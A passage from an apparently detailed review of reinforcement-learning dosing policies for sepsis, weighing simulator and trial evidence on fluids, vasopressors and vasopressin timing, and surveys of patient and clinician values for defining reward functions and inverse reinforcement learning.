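A simulator can prove that a failure is possible and that a standard check can miss it, because the true result is known. This one also isolates the effect of timing, because the simulated clinician acted only on recorded information, so there was no hidden confounding. It cannot show how large the damage would be in sepsis. Its policies used four kinds of information, and Frost and colleagues note that averaging may worsen results more when there are so few. The simulated decision times were random, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient gets worse. Frost and colleagues did not test algorithms that, like the AI Clinician, first build a model of how patients respond.

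The trial also had no policy that was both trained on four-hour blocks and run on a fixed four-hour schedule, a comparison that would help a hospital decide. The simulator allowed decisions every ten minutes or at random intervals, so the 60% loss combines the harm from distorted records with the harm from using a policy at a different pace from the one it learned. A hospital could avoid the second harm by consulting the system only every four hours, but patients would go without updated advice in between.

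Frost and colleagues obtained very similar results in a simple computer game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into lava, so the basic result does not seem specific to insulin.

### Errors that survive a second hospital

Researchers often test a policy on records from other hospitals before they propose it for use. This can expose errors caused by a local habit of recording fluids, an unusual protocol, or a chance pattern among a few hundred patients. For example, in the AI Clinician's fluid curves, giving less than the recommended dose appeared harmful in the Boston records but not elsewhere.

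Errors in the researchers' own methods are harder to expose by testing a policy on another hospital's records. A team that sorts one hospital's records into four-hour blocks will normally do the same with the next hospital's, which will reverse cause and effect in both. If a state includes readings taken after the treatment, the policy will look well informed in every database, but those readings will not be available when a clinician has to choose the treatment. In a similar test within the simulated trial, Frost and colleagues made predictions for virtual patients whose records were not used in training, and the predictions for policies trained on blocks were still far too high.

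The choice of reward, a biased evaluation method and confounding by severity can also carry over from one hospital's data to another's. In nearly all hospitals the untreated patients are the healthiest, so a policy of never treating anyone would look attractive. Results from different hospitals can therefore agree because they share an error, and adding a fourth or fifth database makes that agreement look more convincing.

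Other checks are better suited to these errors. Researchers can rebuild the states from the original timestamps, using only what staff could have known at each decision, and see whether the advice changes. They can also prepare and score simulated records with a known treatment effect in the same way, and see whether they recover that effect. Neither check can detect a cause that nobody recorded. That requires taking the choice of treatment away from the treating doctor, as a randomised trial does.

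## Randomised trials of the treatments the policies favour

Learned policies for sepsis often recommend giving less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, as the AI Clinician does, or starting vasopressin earlier, as OVISS does. Several trials have randomised patients or hospitals to these changes. Each trial assigned one strategy to everyone in a group, so it tests a general change, such as giving less fluid, rather than a policy that varies treatment from patient to patient.

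### Less fluid and earlier vasopressors

Shapiro and Douglas (2023) report CLOVERS, a trial at 60 American centres. It enrolled 1,563 adults with sepsis whose blood pressure stayed low after one to three litres of fluid. Doctors gave one group vasopressors early and little further fluid, and gave the other group more fluid before turning to vasopressors. Over 24 hours, the first group received about 2.1 litres less fluid. By day 90, 14.0% of that group had died before going home, against 14.9% of the other. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 4.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 2.6 more. The trial stopped early because it had become unlikely to show a benefit.

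Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026, *New England Journal of Medicine*) asked a similar question in ARISE FLUIDS. They randomised 1,000 emergency patients at 51 hospitals in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland and analysed the 963 who gave consent. All had an infection, a lactate level above 2 mmol/L, and low blood pressure despite at least a litre of fluid. In the vasopressor group, doctors stopped using fluid to raise blood pressure and started a vasopressor at once, though they could give 250 mL of fluid at a time if the circulation still looked poor. In the fluids group, doctors gave as much as a litre in the first hour and then 500 mL at a time, and started a vasopressor when they judged that more fluid would not help.

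| | Vasopressor group | Fluids group |
|---|---|---|
| Median fluid over 24 hours | 1,140 mL | 2,248 mL |
| Received a vasopressor within 24 hours | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Median time to starting it | 0.4 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Admitted to intensive care | 76.5% | 67.8% |
| Median days alive and out of hospital by day 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Died by day 28 | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Died by day 90 | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Needed a ventilator | 15.4% | 15.1% |
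| Fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema) | 0.6% | 5.0% |

The main outcome was days alive and out of hospital, and the interval for the difference ran from 2.7 days fewer to 2.7 days more. This outcome detects extra deaths poorly. Peake and colleagues counted anyone who died as having 0 days, but the median was 76 days, so it does not change when a patient who would have had 40 days out of hospital dies instead. An intensive-care doctor reviewing the trial for a McMaster University service objected that the measure hides a higher death rate in the vasopressor group.

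The death rates are inconclusive. The risk ratio for death at 90 days was 1.14, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.54, so early vasopressors might prevent about one death in seven or increase deaths by half. Peter Jones, who led the trial in New Zealand, concludes that doctors can safely use either approach (*Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*, a statement from the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand), but the interval is too wide to establish that for survival. Another McMaster reviewer argued that more fluid may offer a substantially better chance of survival, but the CLOVERS results slightly favoured less fluid.

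The difference in pulmonary oedema was clearer, at 3 cases against 24, or about 44 fewer per 1,000 patients. This is roughly twice the estimate in the Japanese guidelines. Doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting, and Peake and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have been more likely to report oedema after giving more fluid. The extra cases did not lead to more use of ventilators.

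Crudely pooling the two trials gives a death rate of 14.9% with less fluid and 14.7% with more. The interval for the difference runs from about 2.6 fewer deaths per 100 patients with less fluid to 3.0 more. The AI Clinician's estimated returns imply about 14 fewer deaths per 100. A general shift from fluid to vasopressors seems very unlikely to produce a benefit nearly that large.

However, the trials did not test everything the AI Clinician recommends. Its advice covers up to 72 hours, while the trials controlled treatment for 24 hours. Patients in ARISE FLUIDS had also received a median of 1.5 litres of fluid before randomisation, so the trial mostly compared amounts of further fluid and cannot show whether patients need the first litre.

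The Surviving Sepsis Campaign issued its 2026 guidelines before the ARISE FLUIDS results appeared, and its suggestion to start with at least 30 mL/kg of fluid still stands. Critical Care Reviews' *ARISE FLUIDS* notes that current guidelines support starting with fluid on low-certainty evidence and put more emphasis on tailoring treatment to the patient. By six hours after randomisation, the vasopressor group had received about 25 mL/kg and the fluids group about 38 mL/kg. Receiving somewhat less fluid than suggested therefore made no detectable difference to the trial's main outcome. EVIS, a British trial of early vasopressors, is still running and should provide more evidence. Its chief investigator discusses ARISE FLUIDS in St Emlyn's' *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial* (2026).

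### Vasopressin, and when to start it

The earlier vasopressin trials tested whether the drug works better than norepinephrine. In VASST, Russell and colleagues (2008) studied 778 patients who were already receiving at least 5 µg of norepinephrine a minute. They added either low-dose vasopressin or more norepinephrine, without telling doctors which. After 28 days, 35.4% of the vasopressin group and 39.3% of the norepinephrine group had died, a difference that chance could easily explain.

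The result looked better in patients with less severe shock, whose norepinephrine dose was below 15 µg a minute. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports their 28-day mortality as 26.5% with vasopressin and 35.7% without (p = 0.05), and their 90-day mortality as 35.8% and 46.1% (p = 0.04). For a 75 kg patient, 15 µg a minute is 0.20 µg/kg/min, the median norepinephrine dose at which OVISS recommends starting vasopressin. This subgroup is therefore the best randomised trial evidence for OVISS's advice, but it is weak evidence because the VASST team had predicted a larger benefit in the sicker patients and found the reverse.

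VANISH, a British trial from 2016 with 409 patients, used vasopressin as the first vasopressor instead of adding it to norepinephrine. *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* reports no significant difference in its main outcome, survival without kidney failure. Deaths were slightly more common with vasopressin (30.9% against 27.5%), but fewer patients needed a kidney machine (25.4% against 35.3%). The odds ratio for needing a kidney machine was about 0.62, compared with the 0.47 OVISS reported for patients whose care matched its rule, so the OVISS kidney finding has some support from a randomised trial.

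*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading studies of artificial intelligence, cites a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) from trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. It considers the mortality benefit in OVISS larger than this evidence suggests, and advises caution. At the death rates in the OVISS datasets, the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.86 to 0.88, at the lower end of the pooled interval. A benefit of that size looks optimistic given the trials, but they do not rule it out.

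None of these trials compared an early start with a late one. Guidelines cited in *ABC'S of AI* note only that some doctors add vasopressin once norepinephrine reaches 0.25 to 0.5 µg/kg/min. VASSPR tested the timing at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes two strategies, one recommending vasopressin when the total dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and the other at 0.4. Each hospital switched between the strategies over time, and every adult who started a vasopressor for septic shock there joined the trial under the strategy in use at the time.

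The results appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026. Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) reports that among 3,959 patients, survival, time since leaving hospital and other measures of recovery over 28 days were similar under both strategies. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly, was slightly more common when treatment started early. Ithan Peltan, the lead investigator, concludes that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before adding an expensive infusion that the patient may not need.

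VASSPR is the most relevant trial for OVISS because its two thresholds lie on either side of OVISS's median starting dose of 0.20 and the clinicians' 0.37. If 30% of patients die, comparing two groups of 1,980 patients each gives a confidence interval for the difference in mortality of about 3 percentage points on either side, or wider if death rates vary between hospitals. An odds ratio of 0.81 would lower mortality from 30% to about 26%, a benefit VASSPR would probably have detected if it applied to the whole group.

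However, the strategies led to different care for only some patients. Someone who never needed 0.1 µg/kg/min would not get vasopressin under either strategy, and someone whose dose rose past 0.4 within minutes would get it at almost the same time under both. Doctors could also ignore the recommendation. If half the patients received different treatment, a benefit of 4 points among them would shrink to 2 points overall, and the trial could easily miss it.

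### What an average can hide

A trial that finds no average difference between two treatments may still include patients who benefit from one of them and patients who are harmed by it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients have weak hearts, and 20% of them die if given more fluid but 10% die if given early vasopressors. For the other 500, the figures are reversed. Either strategy, given to everyone, leads to 150 deaths, so a trial would find no difference. A rule that gave each group its better treatment would lead to 100 deaths.

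In general, let $\tau(x)$ be the amount by which early treatment lowers the risk of death for patients in condition $x$. A trial estimates the average, $\mathbb{E}[\tau(X)]$. Compared with late treatment for everyone, a rule $\pi$ that treats some patients early ($\pi(x)=1$) and the rest late ($\pi(x)=0$) saves

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(X)\,\tau(X)]$$

This can be well above zero when the average is zero. The best possible rule treats early wherever $\tau(x)$ is positive, and with a zero average it saves

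$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\tau(X),0)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|\tau(X)|$$

In the example, the treatment raises or lowers every patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points, so the rule saves 5 lives per 100 patients.

By the same formula, a rule that chooses between two strategies with equal average results could save 14 lives per 100 patients only if the opposing effects averaged 28 percentage points. Whether at least 28 of every 100 patients live or die would have to depend on the choice. The AI Clinician chooses repeatedly among 25 actions, so the limit does not strictly apply to it. But the calculation makes its estimated benefit harder to believe, since nobody has found a characteristic that reverses the effect of fluid so strongly.

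A policy that changes most patients' treatment in the same direction has less room for this defence. OVISS recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%. Suppose an early start lowered mortality by 5 points in that 87%. For the average effect across all patients to be zero, it would have to raise mortality by about 33 points in the remaining 13%:

$$\frac{0.87 \times 5}{0.13} \approx 33$$

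Even if early vasopressin had an average benefit of 2 points that VASSPR did not detect, the harm in the other 13% of patients would have to be about 18 points. The benefit in the 87% is more likely to be small. This objection is much weaker for a policy that recommends vasopressin for a minority of patients, as one of the two-drug policies of Zou and colleagues did for only 12%.

Trials usually compare subgroups to see whether a treatment's effect differs between patients. In ARISE FLUIDS, patients with lower severity scores had 2.6 more days alive and out of hospital with early vasopressors, and sicker patients had 1.1 fewer. This resembles the pattern in VASST, but both intervals include zero, and none of the subgroup comparisons in ARISE FLUIDS found a meaningful difference. Such comparisons are imprecise because, when a trial divides its patients into two equal subgroups, the standard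 error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the overall effect. The trial would need four times as many patients to measure that difference as precisely as the overall effect.

Subgroup results also cannot cover patients whom a trial excluded. Peake and colleagues excluded people with existing conditions, such as heart failure, that require restricting fluid. These patients may be among those for whom the choice matters most, but doctors already know to limit their fluid without a learned policy.

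### A trial of the rule itself

Researchers could begin by reanalysing VASSPR. For each patient whose vasopressor dose reached 0.1 µg/kg/min, they would calculate whether the learned rule recommends vasopressin at that point. They would then compare the trial's two strategies separately among patients for whom the rule recommends starting and those for whom it recommends waiting. The trial's schedule set the strategy, so doctors' unrecorded impressions could not influence who was assigned to an early start. About half the patients would have been assigned the strategy closer to the rule's recommendation, giving a far larger effective sample size than many retrospective evaluations have. If an early start helped the first group no more than the second, the rule would have failed to identify who benefits.

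A new trial to test the learned rule's hour-by-hour advice would need three groups: one receiving usual care, one receiving vasopressin early at a fixed threshold, and one treated according to the rule. The second group is essential because an improvement over usual care might come simply from giving more patients vasopressin sooner. If the rule did no better than the fixed threshold, hospitals could get the same benefit by using the threshold, which needs no software.

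Most of the information would come from patients for whom the strategies disagree. Researchers would need about 5,300 patients across two of the groups to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 30% to 26% between them. If the two strategies gave the same advice for half the patients and the trial enrolled everyone, the expected fall would be 2 points and researchers would need about 21,600 patients. Enrolling patients only when the strategies first disagree would avoid most of this increase, though researchers would have to screen about 10,600 people to find 5,300.

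Randomising at that moment requires software that reads the record as treatment proceeds. Cleveland Clinic is trying something similar in a pilot planned for 300 patients. Decision-support software in the hospital's electronic record randomises adults with septic shock in a medical intensive-care unit to early or usual timing of vasopressin (FindATrial, *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*). The same system could calculate a learned rule's advice.

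When patients are randomised individually, the same doctors treat every group and may start applying the rule's advice to patients assigned to usual care. VASSPR's design reduces that problem because a whole hospital follows one strategy at a time, but it needs more patients. VASSPR enrolled almost 4,000 people in about a year and a half at 13 hospitals, while ARISE FLUIDS took four years to randomise 1,000. A trial as large as VASSPR is therefore practical only if enrolment is part of ordinary care.

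## Surveys of what patients, families and clinicians want

Most learned policies for sepsis are trained to maximize survival, and the trials of fluid and vasopressors mainly measured deaths or days out of hospital. Surveys suggest that patients, relatives and staff also care a great deal about whether survivors can think clearly and live without help. It is much harder to learn from these surveys how much survival someone would give up to avoid disability, and that trade-off is needed to define the reward function.

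### Refusing treatment that would save one's life

Fried and colleagues (2002), in *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients*, questioned 226 people aged 60 or over whose life expectancy was limited by cancer, heart failure or lung disease. In each question, the person would die without the treatment offered. Nearly everyone (98.7%) would accept a treatment with little burden that restored their current health. Of these people, 11.2% would refuse if the treatment meant a long hospital stay, many tests and invasive procedures, 74.4% if it left them with severe physical impairment, and 88.8% if it left them with severe cognitive impairment.

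The questionnaire then varied the chance of a bad outcome. Fewer people chose treatment as that chance rose, and the possibility of impairment deterred more of them than the possibility of death did.

Intensive-care staff gave similar answers about themselves in a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once. In *Intensive care doctors and nurses personal preferences for Intensive Care*, Anstey, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) surveyed 233 doctors and 747 nurses at 13 Australian units. Each scenario stated how many more weeks treatment would last and the risks of death, memory problems, needing care and moving to residential care. Staff chose whether they would want life support continued or stopped. With the best prognosis in the survey (one more week of treatment and a 20% risk of each bad outcome), the odds of stopping were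 0.12, or about 11% of choices. The table shows how one change at a time affects this figure.

| Change from the best prognosis | Odds ratio for stopping, doctors | Odds ratio for stopping, nurses | Implied share of all staff who would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven more weeks of treatment | 1.41 | 1.74 | 17% |
| 80% risk of death | 1.65 | 2.02 | 19% |
| 80% risk of memory and concentration problems | 4.68 | 3.52 | 31% |
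| 80% risk of needing care | 4.29 | 3.94 | 33% |
| 80% risk of residential care | 5.33 | 6.41 | 42% |

Anstey and colleagues conclude that conversations about the goals of care should focus on independence more than on the likelihood of survival. That is reasonable advice for a decision about stopping life support. But neither survey shows that people care less about dying than about disability, because refusing treatment also led to death. Suppose $d$ is the chance of dying despite treatment, $v$ the value of the life a survivor can expect, and $b$ the burden of treatment. With death at 0, treatment is worth having if

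$$(1-d)\,v - b > 0$$

If the burden is small and $v$ is positive, treatment is worth having whether the risk of death is 20% or 80%. If $v$ is negative, treatment is not worth having, however likely the patient is to survive. Answers will therefore depend more on disability than on the risk of death, even among people who value survival highly.

A dosing policy usually involves a different choice, between two treatments that both offer a good chance of survival. *Patient preferences for outcomes in critical care trials (OPTICS)* asked a group of older citizens (mean age 72) about such a choice. Of the 27 who answered, 24 would accept a treatment with higher mortality if it gave survivors a better quality of life. Only 16 of 27 said they would refuse a treatment that offered better survival but a worse quality of life. At least eight people therefore chose quality of life in the first question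 but not in the second. They may have imagined changes of different sizes, since the questions as reported did not say how large either change was.

*What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making* (2025) had 333 volunteers at a Dutch fair for people over 50 choose between treatments for a life-threatening disease. Most put independence first and life expectancy second, and extra life expectancy made a treatment more attractive only when it reached two years. The volunteers were well enough to attend a fair, so their answers may differ from those of patients in septic shock.

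Averages also hide differences between groups of patients. *Population Preferences for Treatment in Life-Limiting Illness* (2025) describes a choice experiment by Finkelstein and colleagues that found three groups of cancer patients. One favoured palliative care, another favoured treatment to extend life, and the third would trade length of life against its quality. A reward based on the average patient would suit the first two groups badly.

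### States worse than death

In *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses*, Rubin, Buehler and Halpern (2016) asked 180 hospital patients aged 60 or over with advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease to rate states of disability on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". Almost 70% rated incontinence, or relying on a breathing tube to live, as equal to or worse than death, according to Quartz's *Four things dying people agree*. Slightly more than half rated incontinence as worse than death, The Pennsylvania Gazette reports. Many also gave low ratings to being bedbound or always confused.

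Rubin does not take these answers literally. In CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, she notes that each question was about a single problem, which can make people overlook everything else in their lives. Some patients may have imagined incontinence as part of a general decline. Most were not living in the states they rated, and people often adapt to conditions they once thought intolerable.

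Longer interviews give a better idea of what people fear. In *What Matters to Patients and Their Families During and After Critical Illness*, Auriemma, Harhay and colleagues (2021) found that survival mattered to intensive-care patients and their families, but most attached conditions to it. Participants described severe cognitive or physical disability, dependence on machines and constant severe pain as worse than death. On a SAGE Palliative Medicine podcast (2022), Auriemma discusses a later study of 29 older adults with serious illnesses. The most common features of states they considered worse than death were being a burden on loved ones and losing human connection, neither of which a physical disability score would measure.

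Researchers need these judgements as numbers to define a reward. In the time trade-off method, people say how much of their remaining life they would give up to spend the rest in good health. A person who finds nine months in good health as desirable as a year in her current condition has a utility of 0.75. *Health values of the seriously ill* used this method with 1,438 hospital patients from a group with an expected six-month mortality of about 50%. Their mean utility for their current health was 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Because utilities cannot exceed 1, a spread this wide means that some patients would give up hardly any time and others a great deal.

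The numbers also depend on the circumstances people imagine. In *Does context matter?* (2025), members of the public assigned values to descriptions from a standard health questionnaire. In one version, the person described also had three months to live and limited support.

| Country | Share of health states valued below death, no context | Share with three months to live and limited support |
|---|---|---|
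| Australia | 15.5% | 32.5% |
| Ireland | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom | 12.2% | 24.6% |

The share at least doubled in every country, even though the descriptions of health were the same. Teams could therefore get different rewards, and perhaps different policies, depending on whether they took their utilities from a general population survey or from a survey that described serious illness.

### Patients, relatives, researchers and staff

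Researchers seem to give survival more weight than survivors do, but the size of the gap depends on the question asked. In *Perspectives of survivors, families and researchers on key outcomes for research*, Dinglas, Chessare and colleagues asked 78 survivors of acute respiratory distress syndrome (a severe form of lung failure), 80 relatives and 121 researchers whether every study of patients after discharge should measure each of 19 outcomes.

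| Outcome | Survivors in favour | Researchers in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 72% | 95% |
| Physical function | 94% | 94% |
| Cognitive function | 96% | 92% |
| Return to work or earlier activities | 94% | 92% |
| Mental health | 92% | 88% |

Survival had the second-lowest support among survivors and the highest among researchers. However, the question was about research on people who had already left hospital, and the survivors answered it an average of more than three years after their illness. They could consider survival less important to measure in such studies and still value it as an outcome of treatment.

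A later survey that asked directly about priorities had a different result. In *Hierarchy of Preferred Patient Outcomes Among Survivors of Acute Respiratory Failure* (2025), Bose, Novack, Dinglas and colleagues had 40 survivors and 10 caregivers rank nine aspects of recovery. Survival came first at discharge, after three months and after six, followed by cognitive and physical function. The study was small and included only patients who had gone home from hospital, so it left out those who fared worst.

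*International Survey to Establish Prioritized Outcomes for Trials*, which concerned COVID-19, suggests that patients, the public and health professionals may differ in how much importance they give the same outcome. Death came first, or tied for first, in all three groups. Patients and relatives rated its importance at 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 9, the public at 8.3 and health professionals at 9.0.

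Anstey and colleagues compared the intensive-care staff they surveyed with 984 members of the Australian public who took almost the same survey. The public was more likely to choose to stop treatment when the prognosis was good, but a worse prognosis changed their answers less. A high risk of residential care multiplied the public's odds of choosing to stop by 2.07, compared with 6.09 for staff. Staff may have a clearer picture of what each prognosis means. Careless answers could also produce this pattern, because random choices push every percentage towards 50%, so some of the gap may not reflect a difference in values.

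The staff also said what the medical consensus in their own unit would be for a patient with the same condition. In 27% of nurses' answers and 23% of doctors', the unit would continue treatment that the respondent would not want. In only 4% and 7%, respectively, the respondent would want treatment that the unit would not continue.

Researchers have tried to agree on shared priorities by developing core outcome sets, which are agreed minimum lists of outcomes that every trial in a field should report. Kjær, Bruun and colleagues (2025), in *A Core Outcome Set for Adult General ICU Patients*, began with 329 outcomes from published research and reduced them to 50. Danish survivors, relatives, clinicians and researchers rated these in three rounds, and saw the other groups' scores before rating again. An outcome reached consensus within a group if at least 70% rated it critical and no more than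 15% rated it unimportant. After further discussion, and review by panels in 13 other countries, six outcomes remained: survival, time free of life support, time free of delirium, time out of hospital, health-related quality of life, and cognitive function.

Two of the panels wanted "out of hospital" to include a return to the patient's earlier condition, and one rejected delirium as too hard to assess. Clinicians and researchers made up 132 of the 217 panel members, which may have influenced the list. The OPTICS citizens, for example, put delirium and time in hospital among their three least important outcomes. Time out of hospital is also a poor measure of how someone lives at home, and *Measuring quality-weighted hospital-free days in acute respiratory failure* (2024) describes an attempt to adjust it for quality of life.

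Someone designing a reward can check it against the list for missing outcomes. A policy that aims only at survival ignores five of the six, and the sepsis databases do not include quality of life or cognitive function after discharge. The list does not weight the outcomes, so a designer cannot use it to determine how many fewer days of delirium would justify a small increase in the risk of death. Sepsis survivors, carers and clinicians separately included the lasting effects of the illness among their *Top 10 research priorities for sepsis research* (2025).

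### Different values or different expectations

A doctor and a daughter may disagree about continuing treatment because they value disability differently, or because they expect different chances of recovery. Suppose a patient will survive, either independently, with a value of 1, or with a severe disability that both of them value at −0.5. If $p$ is the chance of independence, continuing has a value of

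$$p - 0.5(1-p) = 1.5p - 0.5$$

Continuing is better than death if $p$ is above one third. A daughter who expects a 50% chance would continue, and a doctor who expects 20% would stop, although they share values. Better information about the prognosis could resolve this disagreement. If both expected 50% but the doctor valued the disability at −1.5, they would still disagree, and better information would not help.

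Surveys of real cases often mix differences in what people want with differences in what they expect to happen. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians disagreed with patients or their surrogates about whether treatment was appropriate in about a third of cases. We can't tell from that figure alone how many of these disagreements involved the likely outcome. Choice experiments avoid much of this problem by giving all respondents the same probabilities, though respondents may not believe them.

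Patients' expectations seem to affect what they ask for. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) describes three studies in which patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences. In one of these studies, they moved towards more aggressive care.

When a team builds a policy, the chance of recovery belongs in the model of how patients respond to treatment, and the value of recovery belongs in the reward. If the team bases the reward on how much treatment relatives say they want, it may treat their mistaken hopes of recovery as values. Using clinicians' answers to the same question could build undue pessimism into the reward.

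### When the patient cannot answer

Few patients in intensive care can take part in decisions about life support, as *I Wish I Knew* (2025) notes, so doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative. The surrogate is meant to choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test how well surrogates do this by asking patients who can still answer what they would choose in hypothetical scenarios, then asking their surrogates to predict those choices.

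In 2006, Shalowitz and colleagues found and reviewed 16 of these experiments, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers (*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive. Surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices 68% of the time (*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*). Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than legally assigned next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference.

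Later evidence is similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports a median agreement of 71% (range 33% to 100%) for scenarios involving cognitive impairment. It also includes two studies from the 1990s in which surrogates did better after discussing preferences with the patient or hearing the patient talk about values, so these conversations may help in some circumstances.

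Percentage agreement can make surrogates look more perceptive than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs on stroke treatment. For a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted the patient's answer 96% of the time. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who knew nothing about the patient and always answered yes would have done slightly better. The kappa statistic corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

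$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.96 - 0.951}{1 - 0.951} \approx 0.18$$

Agreement on whether the patient would join a trial with an adaptive design was no better than chance (kappa −0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This is a problem for any planned trial of a learned policy that relies on relatives' consent.

*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that surrogates may make errors because they apply their own attitudes to risk. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of an algorithm that predicts a patient's wishes. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than trying to predict the patient's wishes.

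### Answers that change

A patient's own earlier statement can replace a surrogate's guess, but it may be out of date. Murali and colleagues reviewed 25 studies in which 5,711 seriously ill people answered questions about their goals or treatment preferences at least twice. In ten of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their answer at least once.

This probably overstates how unstable people's values are. The review counted any change, and where a study gave several figures it used the highest. Studies with more interviews also had more chances to find a change. If patients had a 10% chance of giving a different answer at each interview after the first, 10% would change with two interviews and 47% with seven, even if the differences were only slips or passing moods. The review also excluded studies of acute illness, so its figures may not apply to sepsis.

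*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people, whose situation is closer to that of many sepsis survivors. Participants rated six goals over 24 weeks. At the start, 43% rated extending life as important, compared with 86% for remaining independent. Ratings of extending life stayed the same in 61% of participants, while ratings of each of the other five goals stayed the same in at least 80%. Extending life, which learned policies usually maximise, was the least stable goal and the one the fewest people considered important.

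Adaptation raises a harder problem, because a person may value life with a disability differently after living with it. Of the two hypothetical policies at the start, A saved more lives and B left fewer survivors disabled. Someone who valued life with the disability at 0.6 before her illness and 0.9 a year afterwards would choose B beforehand and A later. The earlier choice reflects her values when the decision was made and the later one reflects her experience of living with the disability, so neither is simply a mistake about the facts.

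Relying on survivors also has a drawback because patients who died cannot say whether the treatment was worth its burden. Not all survivors adapt, either. *Patients' Outcomes After Acute Respiratory Failure* reports that some were grateful and closer to their families, while others were isolated and wished they had not survived. A Danish project, *Public versus patient health preferences*, plans to use time trade-off with 300 intensive-care survivors and compare their values with the public's. The comparison could show how much the values depend on who is asked, but it cannot determine whose values a hospital should use.

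People may also choose differently when the decision is real. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* found that most older patients would accept treatments such as resuscitation or ventilation in their current health, but fewer would accept them when imagining being terminally ill or dependent. Some of this drop is expected because the imagined states were worse. But if people adapt to dependence, or want more treatment as death approaches, some who refuse treatment in a survey would accept it when they faced the actual decision.

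Hypothetical answers are better evidence of which outcomes matter to people than of exactly how they would trade one outcome against another. People in different countries and groups, surveyed with different methods, say that thinking clearly and living independently are important, so this finding is unlikely to come from one badly worded question. Designing a dosing policy requires finer judgements, such as whether two more survivors per 100 patients would justify five more cases of lasting disability. Most of these surveys asked people whether they would accept or refuse treatment, or which outcomes they considered important, and those answers do not show how a person would make that trade-off.

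## Inferring goals from clinicians' choices and notes

Some researchers try to infer the reward from what clinicians have done or written, instead of asking people about trade-offs or setting points by hand as the OVISS team did. But a record of a choice rarely includes the reason for it, and very different reasons can lead to the same choice.

### Working backwards from treatment to reward

Reinforcement learning normally starts with a reward and looks for the best policy, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make someone's observed behaviour sensible. In an early intensive-care example, *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) inferred clinicians' goals from treatment records they described as "presumably optimal". The method needs some assumption like this, because choices are evidence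 about goals only if people make them partly to achieve those goals.

Most methods allow for some mistakes. A common version assumes that clinicians choose an action more often the better it is:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q_\theta(s,a)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q_\theta(s,a')/\tau\big)}$$

Here $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the expected return from action $a$ under a candidate reward with parameters $\theta$, and $\tau$ sets how random the choices are. The likelihood of the records is the product of these probabilities over every patient $n$ and time step $t$:

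$$L(\theta) = \prod_{n,t} \pi_\theta(a_{nt} \mid s_{nt})$$

The algorithm searches for the reward that maximizes this product. Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded condition, and doctors start vasopressin in 20 and wait in 80. With $\tau = 1$, the likelihood is highest when waiting is worth $\ln(80/20)$, or about 1.39, more than starting. With $\tau = 2$, the difference is 2.77. The same records therefore fit a strong preference that doctors follow loosely and a weak one that they follow closely equally well.

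### A habit, a shortage and a value judgment

At least three explanations fit these 100 decisions equally well.

| Explanation | Why doctors waited in 80 patients | What they would choose with a free hand |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | The unit has always waited, and most of its doctors never consider starting early | Unknown |
| Drug shortage | The pharmacy had enough vasopressin for only 20 patients | Start in all 100 |
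| Value judgment | They expected an early start to save a few more lives but cost more survivors their fingers or toes, and thought this too high a price for most patients | Wait in 80 |

The likelihood is the same in each case, so the algorithm infers the same advantage of 1.39 for waiting. A policy that maximises this reward would always wait. After a shortage ended, it would keep rationing the drug even though the pharmacy could supply everyone.

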